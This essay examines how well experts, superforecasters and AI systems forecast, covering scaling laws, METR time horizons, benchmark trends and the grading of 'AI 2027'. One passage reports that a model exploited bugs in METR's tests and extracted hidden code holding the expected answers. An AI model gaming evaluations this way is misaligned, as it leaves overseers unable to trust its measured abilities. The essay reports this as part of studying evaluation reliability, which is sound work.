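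If experts' advantage depends on causal regularity, it should be larger on some questions about AI than on others. Predicting which countries will be able to train the most advanced systems in 2040 looks a bit like predicting nuclear proliferation, since those countries will probably need scarce equipment and a great deal of money. Predicting what will have happened to legal work by then looks more like predicting border changes, so expertise should help less.

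The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Specialists in nuclear weapons put the chance of one within 25 years at 11%, and non-specialists put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one, and nobody can tell from a single run of history how close it came. For the next hundred years the two groups gave similar estimates, 40% and 42%, so whatever the specialists knew that made them less worried about the first 25 years hardly affected their longer forecast.

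### Social scientists in a pandemic

Tetlock's specialists gave odds on single events, but many questions about AI and society concern trends, such as wages or public trust. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists predict trends. In May 2020, 86 teams received about three years of monthly American data and forecast the next twelve months. They could choose from twelve series, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and several measures of racial and gender bias. In November, 120 teams forecast the remaining six months with newer data.

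The organisers compared the teams with three crude statistical rules, which used the historical average, a random walk (the latest value plus random changes like those in the past) and a straight line fitted to past data. In the first round, the teams beat all three rules on only one of the twelve series. In the second, they beat all three on five series, but on polarisation their errors were about twice those of the straight line. The organisers also gave the first-round task to 802 members of the public. The social scientists were significantly better than the public on four series and no better on the other eight.

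Teams whose members had published research on the topic made smaller errors, as did teams that had experience of forecasting tournaments, used past data or used simpler statistical models. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of building a model from the data, and in the first round these teams were not significantly more accurate than the public.

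Expertise helped only slightly here. After the organisers adjusted for other differences between teams, a team's published research on the topic accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The nuclear specialists had a much larger advantage. The test was also unusually hard. Several series jumped early in the pandemic and then drifted back, so the first forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the last six, the reverse of the usual pattern. If advanced AI disrupts society as suddenly as the pandemic did, people who know the society well may be no better prepared than these teams were.

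### Experts and superforecasters on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions directly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock heads, ran it from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT launched. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants forecast alone at first and later in teams that mixed the two groups.

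The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Opinions varied widely within each group. Participants argued for months, with rewards for persuasion, but the gap between the groups barely narrowed.

Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already thought AI dangerous were probably more likely to become experts on its dangers and to accept the invitation to take part. Some superforecasters, by contrast, suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of the hype they had seen before. Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but the tournament also included many questions about the nearer future.

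By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and described the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

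Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups, so asking many people mattered more than choosing which group to ask. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or trends that continued.

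Both groups' AI forecasts were badly wrong in the same direction. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
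| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no event gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82. The experts did much better than the superforecasters, but both did far worse than if they had always said 50%. The four rows are closer to one test than to four independent ones, because language models improved faster than expected and that affected all of them.

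The experts' smaller error on AI may reflect optimism rather than technical knowledge, because experts also expected more progress than superforecasters on climate technology, and there they were further off. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts predicted a price of $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps AI experts understood something about their field that climate experts didn't about theirs, or perhaps experts in general are hopeful about the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field that progressed quickly. Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations left the same doubt about computing. A series of AI questions on which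 progress fell short of everyone's forecasts would help to settle which explanation is right, because experts who were merely optimistic would then do worse than superforecasters.

FRI had also hoped to use the near-term scores to judge whose long-run views to trust, but people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

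### A running panel on AI

The tournament was held only once, before ChatGPT was released. Since June 2025, FRI has also surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy specialists.

In the first three surveys, experts disagreed a great deal, but whether they built AI or studied labour markets, for example, did little to explain the disagreement. FRI compared the expert groups in pairs on every question about the pace of AI and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. However, the groups were so small that the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, and an economist who joins a panel on AI probably knows far more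 about the technology than most economists.

Superforecasters agreed with the experts on 69% of questions and usually expected less progress on the rest. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of questions.

FRI first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. It corrected the wording in November 2025, after readers pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario came closest to reality. The 23% figure is therefore what experts expected other experts to say, and it can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress. A panellist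 could be almost certain that the rapid scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it has, just as someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the most sceptical quarter gave about 30% or less. If Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, this happened about a year after the survey. In that case, a 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, an 81% forecast 0.04 and a 30% forecast 0.49. These scores favour the optimists, but any result before 2040 would have done so, because the question could not resolve as "no" until then.

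### AI systems as forecasters

Whether experts or generalists forecast better may matter less if a machine can beat both. FRI tests whether one can with ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers are not yet known. Software generates the benchmark's dataset questions, which are about future values in series of economic, political and other data. Its market questions come from prediction websites and more often concern one-off events. When the benchmark began, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that language models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster.

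They have since caught up, or nearly. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), which gives the corresponding Brier scores as 0.039 and 0.059. These figures fit the formula

score = 100 × (1 − √B),

where B is the Brier score, so always saying 50% would score 50. In July, FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best came from a company called Cassi AI, whose system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The columnist Harford has since given the overall scores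 as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special preparation.

In February, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, as Good Judgment reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI matched that score within months, sooner than the panel had expected, although the prediction was about beating it.

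One reason to be careful with this result is that FRI last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it compares today's systems with a statistical estimate of how superforecasters would do now. That estimate becomes less reliable every year, and FRI planned a new round of predictions for the autumn of 2026. The comparison may also be unfair to either side. A reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that it compared one model with the median of a crowd, the same mistake as in the old comparisons of superforecasters with analysts. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which pools several models.

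A more damaging criticism is that forecasters answering the market questions can see the current market price, which already reflects the judgement of everyone who has traded. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many forecasters improved on the price they saw. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, 442 had done worse than they would have by copying the price, and none had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. These two may be level on the market questions partly because both stay close to the price when it is good.

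People are also slightly ahead in tests outside ForecastBench. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the forecasting site's professional forecasters narrowly beat the bots in a tournament from January to April 2026. Hobbyists had built seven of the ten best bots. Earlier claims of parity have not always held up. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, describes one in which a model scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had first applied a statistical correction to the model's probabilities but not to the crowd's. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The model may also have seen articles published after the events it was asked to predict.

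The same problem makes it hard to test AI forecasters over long ranges. ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its scores mainly reflect questions that resolve within weeks or months. To test whether a system can match Tetlock's nuclear specialists at 25 years, researchers would have to wait until 2051, or train a model only on documents from before 1997 and ask it about the world in 2022. The cutoff is needed because a modern model's training data already includes which countries tested a bomb. Nobody yet has good evidence that AI systems forecast decades ahead any better than people do.

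It is also unclear how much better any forecaster could get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* compares skilled forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, with the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Prediction markets in sport improve on that by only 0.04. Metaculus's professional forecasters, who mostly answer questions about world politics, improve on it by 0.13, to about 0.12. AI systems could do much better than the best people if most of the remaining error is epistemic (due to missing knowledge), but will stay close to them if most of it is aleatory (due to chance).

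### Would a better forecaster need too much data?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein expects much of the uncertainty about society to remain. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* sets out his reply to people who hope that AI will make central planning work. Planners in the twentieth century failed partly because they could not gather enough information, and Sunstein argues that AI has the same difficulty. Some predictions, such as the result of a coin toss, need near-perfect values for an enormous number of variables. Others concern complex systems, whose parts keep influencing one another. Sunstein follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that such systems could make prediction impossible. For example, whether two people will fall in love may depend on their childhoods, and also on the weather on a particular morning if it determines whether they meet.

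Sunstein relies mainly on the Fragile Families Challenge, which is weaker evidence about whole societies than about individuals. The Challenge also predates current AI systems, though a better model probably could not have accounted for a neighbour whom no survey mentioned.

He accepts that a machine that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, so his claim is mostly that the future is unknowable in practice. He also accepts that AI can sometimes help people forecast better than they can alone, and that with enough data it might give accurate ranges of probability even for a complex system. As AI improves, some of those ranges may narrow, while others will stay wide regardless. This is enough to support the argument that expertise helps, which requires only that expertise give better odds than ignorance. But it gives no way to tell in advance which ranges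 will narrow, and the long-range record so far consists of one clear success, on nuclear weapons, and one failure, on borders.

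## What can technical knowledge predict about AI systems themselves?

Technical knowledge should help most with questions about the systems themselves, before employers, courts and voters have reacted to them. But most forecasts of AI capability start by measuring past progress and assuming it will continue, which takes little expertise. How well this works depends on how long trends last and whether the measurements capture anything that matters.

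### From a trend to a forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk. They put themselves at various dates in the past, forecast later costs from the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

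Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Taking logarithms turns a steady percentage fall in cost into a straight line. The shocks accumulate because a lucky invention this year lowers the starting point for every later year.

To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster averages the yearly change over the last m years, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to today's value. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks will add up, and their expected squared total is τ, in units of K². Her estimate of the drift will also be slightly wrong, by an expected squared amount of 1/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². The expected squared error is therefore proportional to

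τ + τ²/m.

With five years of data (m = 5), this is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 10 + 100/5 = 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The squared error is 25 times as large for the ten-year forecast, so the typical error, its square root, is five times as large. Farmer and Lafond also multiply by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same five years. This doubles both figures, to 2.4 and 60.

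Transistor costs, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with a K of 0.24. A forecaster who got those figures from five years of data would predict a 148-fold fall over the next ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 6.4 in either direction. Neither a 23-fold nor a 950-fold fall would be very surprising. That range is wide, but it still rules out many outcomes, including costs staying about the same. With 38 years of data, the typical error would shrink to a factor of 2.4, and most of what remained would come from future shocks. More data therefore removes the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but the rest is aleatory for a forecaster using this method.

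AI is a difficult case for the formula. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and AI is improving very fast. Its records are also short, and with yearly data the correction factor isn't defined for records of three years or less.

The test also somewhat favoured trends, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Forecasters can't know for certain which group a young technology will end up in. Trends sometimes broke among the technologies they kept, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

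None of this required them to know how a transistor works. Knowing a technology doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. They mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. An AI engineer therefore has to forecast better than someone who simply extends a trend line on a graph. She might do so by choosing a better quantity to extrapolate, or by understanding why a trend has held and what would end it.

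### Predicting a model's error

There is one quantity that AI engineers can forecast remarkably well. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this on average. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form, which in slightly different notation is

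L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ.

L is the loss, p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and d is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other quantities from small models. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, because nobody can predict every next word.

Suppose that E is 2, the other two terms are each 0.4, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 2.8. Making the model ten times larger halves the second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and using ten times as much data halves the third. Together, these changes reduce the loss to 2.4, but they take a hundred times as much computation because the whole model has to process every piece of data. Another hundredfold increase would reduce the loss only to 2.2. Each improvement takes far more computation than the last, but an engineer can calculate its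 size before training the model.

*Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small training runs in particle physics and used it to predict the loss of five larger models, which took up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The biggest error was 0.66%. None of the forecasts of societies, careers or wars in earlier sections was nearly as accurate.

Finding the law takes skill, however. Before training a model, engineers choose settings such as how fast it should learn, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size of model, they couldn't see any law in the results. The law was roughly visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Even then, small errors in the fit grew when they extrapolated it. They also note that the two most influential studies of scaling,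 from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about whether developers should use extra computation mainly to enlarge their models or to increase model size and data equally. Developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little data.

A scaling law also contains no dates. To predict the loss in 2028, a forecaster has to know how much computation companies will have bought by then, which depends on chip supply and investors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists computing trends, investment and scaling laws among the inputs that provide real information about the near future. Language models largely drafted the report under the researchers' direction.

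### Predicting what a model can do

People want to know whether a language model can write a program or draft a contract, and these abilities are much harder to predict than its loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic account of this difference. Versions of OpenAI's early model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, managed 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. The loss is like the season's average because it covers a huge variety of text, of which three-digit addition is a tiny part.

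Scoring can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. If a task has ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95% it will succeed 60% of the time. Scoring each step would give researchers some warning of the leap they would see if they recorded only completed tasks, though changing the scoring doesn't remove every leap.

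In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or even got worse as models improved. Details of the experiment also mattered. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose steadily in one research group's tests but rose and fell in another's. Most of the models were small, and some were too weak for any trend to show, so the 39% may not apply to the systems that companies sell.

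Later work is more encouraging. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the past progress of many models and used it to predict their future accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives smaller models hints on a benchmark, measures how much the hints help, and uses the results to predict how a larger model will do without hints.

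Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high a model trained with a given amount of computation can score on a benchmark after developers have finished refining it. This is closer to what a buyer or regulator would want to know. For each amount of computation, they used data from thousands of models to estimate a ceiling that about 2% of models should exceed. They then tested these ceilings on models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models above the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended share. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, because developers were getting more out of the same computation.

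That is a good but limited result for technical forecasting. Zhang and colleagues compared new models with older ones of similar size, so they did not test predictions about models larger than any yet built. The periods they compared were also only about three months apart. The exception was mathematics, where AI has since surprised people most.

A forecaster also has to think of an ability before she can predict it. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that developers may not know a finished model has an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, soon worked out how to make it discuss anything they liked. The game's makers could not have known from scaling laws to look for that.

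### Task horizons

METR, which evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure their ability on a scale that people can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI system. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a programming job that would take an expert two hours.

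METR gives each system a set of software tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where a higher α means a more capable system, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, then log₂ t is 7 and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. For an 80% chance of success the left-hand side is 1.39, which gives a horizon of only 26 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore pay more attention to the second number, though the first gets most of the publicity.

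The 50% horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on where the forecaster starts the trend. In January, METR (2026) published revised estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, with three doubling times. The table shows what each implies if it lasts for three years. The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, and assumes a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour working year.

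| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 48 times | 6 weeks |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 330 times | 44 weeks |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 5,300 times | 14 years |

All three rows come from the same measurements. A system that can do six weeks of a programmer's work would be very useful, while one that can do fourteen years of it might replace whole teams. A forecaster can't choose between the rows by fitting the curve more carefully. She has to decide whether something changed permanently around 2024, and knowing how developers train the systems helps her do that.

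The doubling times also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected some of the old ones, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For the same systems, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Another problem is that METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's own data, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons since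 2024 came from AI systems passing through this easier range.

The growth in time horizons can't all have come from the easy stretch, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. Beyond the easy stretch, then, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, although two models are weak evidence of a trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

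### Why the newest measurements are unreliable

METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task at which it fails half the time. This requires plenty of tasks that the system fails, but the best systems now complete nearly all of METR's tasks. Timothy Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the low end of that interval, the model would have been no better than its predecessor. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

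METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks in the collection are at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. So when METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, that result was close to the limit of what its tasks could measure.

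A newer difficulty is that models can cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had examined with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts, and that METR trusted neither figure. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 88.6 days.

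METR has since relied on other evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, chosen to show whether the model could speed up AI research. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to such research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. This makes forecasting difficult, because the trend is least certain at its newest end, where forecasters have to start extrapolating.

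### How the trends have done so far

Some of the biggest surprises have been scores on single benchmarks. When Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures aren't quite comparable because Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, corrected many of the problems in between, but errors in the problems can't explain most of the rise.

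Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. A forecast of 80% for the end of the year could have been too high or too low, depending on which score counted.

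Scores near zero give a forecaster almost no trend to extend, for the same reason as in the ten-step task, but she could have used a base rate. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Someone who knew only that would have expected the new tests to saturate by about 2027 or 2028. Her forecast would have been too late, but much closer than that of someone who saw a score of 0.5% and concluded that the puzzles were beyond AI.

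Combining many benchmarks gives a smoother record. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses results from many tests to put AI systems on a single scale, even if they did not all take the same tests. Epoch AI has estimated the index's recent growth at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a forecaster extending that rate would have expected a score of about 166 thirteen months later. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166. This match slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch estimated the rate partly from data collected after GPT-5's release. Still, 2026 would have surprised someone following the index much less than someone following FrontierMath.

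The steadiness comes from averaging, which hides differences that may matter more than the total. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index but only 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The scale also has no everyday meaning, so a forecaster may be quite sure that the best system will gain another 15 points next year without knowing whether it will be able to do a junior lawyer's job.

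The trend may already be accelerating. METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, based on work by four researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If the whole index sped up by the same amount, next year's gain would be 20 to 45 points. Zvi admits that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included.

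So outsiders who extrapolate trends in AI may now be missing the most important data points. They can't easily check them either, because Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

### Grading "AI 2027"

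"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of the most detailed forecasts based on these trends. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI systems take over more and more AI research, and progress accelerates until the systems far surpass people. The group's review of its own forecast, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concludes that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace.

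If that pace continued, a development the scenario places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. An 18-month delay is a large error for anyone planning around the scenario, but a small one for long-range AI forecasting, where experts' dates often differ by fifty years. It also seems less of a problem than usual that the forecasters graded their own work, since they gave numbers in advance and reported that their predictions had been too fast.

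Some people who had expected slower progress were later impressed by the scenario's predictions. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, studied the scenario's models before publication and concluded that superhuman programming would take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. He added that the scenario's own forecasters had shifted their estimates towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then shifted them back.

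These reversals show how much judgement goes into extrapolating a trend. The group's main forecast is for an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

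If horizons double every four months, a system reaches a one-year horizon about six months before a three-year one. A large part of the change in his date could therefore have come from revising his view of the horizon required, which METR's chart doesn't show. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this was a "huge" weakness, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Their dates hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, though all these methods extrapolate from the same few years of rapid growth.

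After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". Within a year, the best-known forecast of this kind had gone from looking too fast to looking possibly about right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a good reason to expect more such swings: small changes in how fast something accelerates can greatly change when it arrives. He puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

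### Wrong ruler, or slow learners?

Sceptics object that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can mark. Timothy Lee points out that much real work isn't like this. People have to find out what the task is, deal with colleagues and adjust when the goal changes, and they may still disagree about whether the result is any good. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google now confirm the problem. He finds that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart or "AI 2027" would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than either had predicted.

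This is probably the sceptics' best argument, because it uses the work that people actually want done. But four months is a short time, and company data are biased because they depend partly on what employees choose to hand over to AI. If employees keep giving it two-hour jobs because those worked last month, nobody will find out whether it could do a two-week job. Naam also depends on what the companies release, and he complains that Anthropic has published less than OpenAI.

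Another objection is that trends end. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the fast growth since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had begun to put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If a company raises this from 1% of its computation to 50%, it can't repeat that fiftyfold increase, because the share can only double once more before it reaches 100%. After that, progress from this source can grow only as fast as total computation. Companies may also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026.

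In the argument about reinforcement learning, technical knowledge adds to the trend by identifying a cause, a reason the cause must weaken and roughly when it will. The forecast could still be wrong, because developers might find another source of improvement first. If METR is right about Anthropic, developers may have found one in AI itself. Nobody can properly check the forecast while the time horizons of the newest models are so uncertain.

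People who trust the trends reply that sceptics have been surprised more often. They can cite many recent examples, such as the 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks. METR's own staff had not expected the acceleration they found at Anthropic, according to Zvi, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

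That record is narrower than it looks, though, because most of the surprises, including those in the tournament, share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Over a longer period, optimists have been wrong too, starting with the scientists who proposed the Dartmouth conference. The grading of "AI 2027" also shows that people who follow the trends can still predict faster progress than occurs.

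The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Anyone who said that AI wouldn't solve FrontierMath by 2026 was wrong, and should trust their intuitions less next time. But another high score doesn't refute someone who doubts that high scores show AI can manage a six-month project with a vague brief and a difficult client. To test whether it can, researchers would have to give AI systems many such projects and wait six months, by which time the developers would have released newer systems.

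## Does knowing what AI can do tell us what society will do with it?

Suppose researchers ran those six-month projects and AI systems completed most of them. Engineers would know much more about what AI can do, but that knowledge would still become less useful at each later step, from deployment to institutional response to the social outcome.

### How much information survives

Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality. Suppose X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X has no other connection with Z. Then

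I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information that knowing X gives about Y. In plain words, knowing the start of a chain can't tell anyone more about its end than about its middle. In the children's game where each player whispers a sentence to the next, someone who knows the original sentence has less and less idea what the later players will hear.

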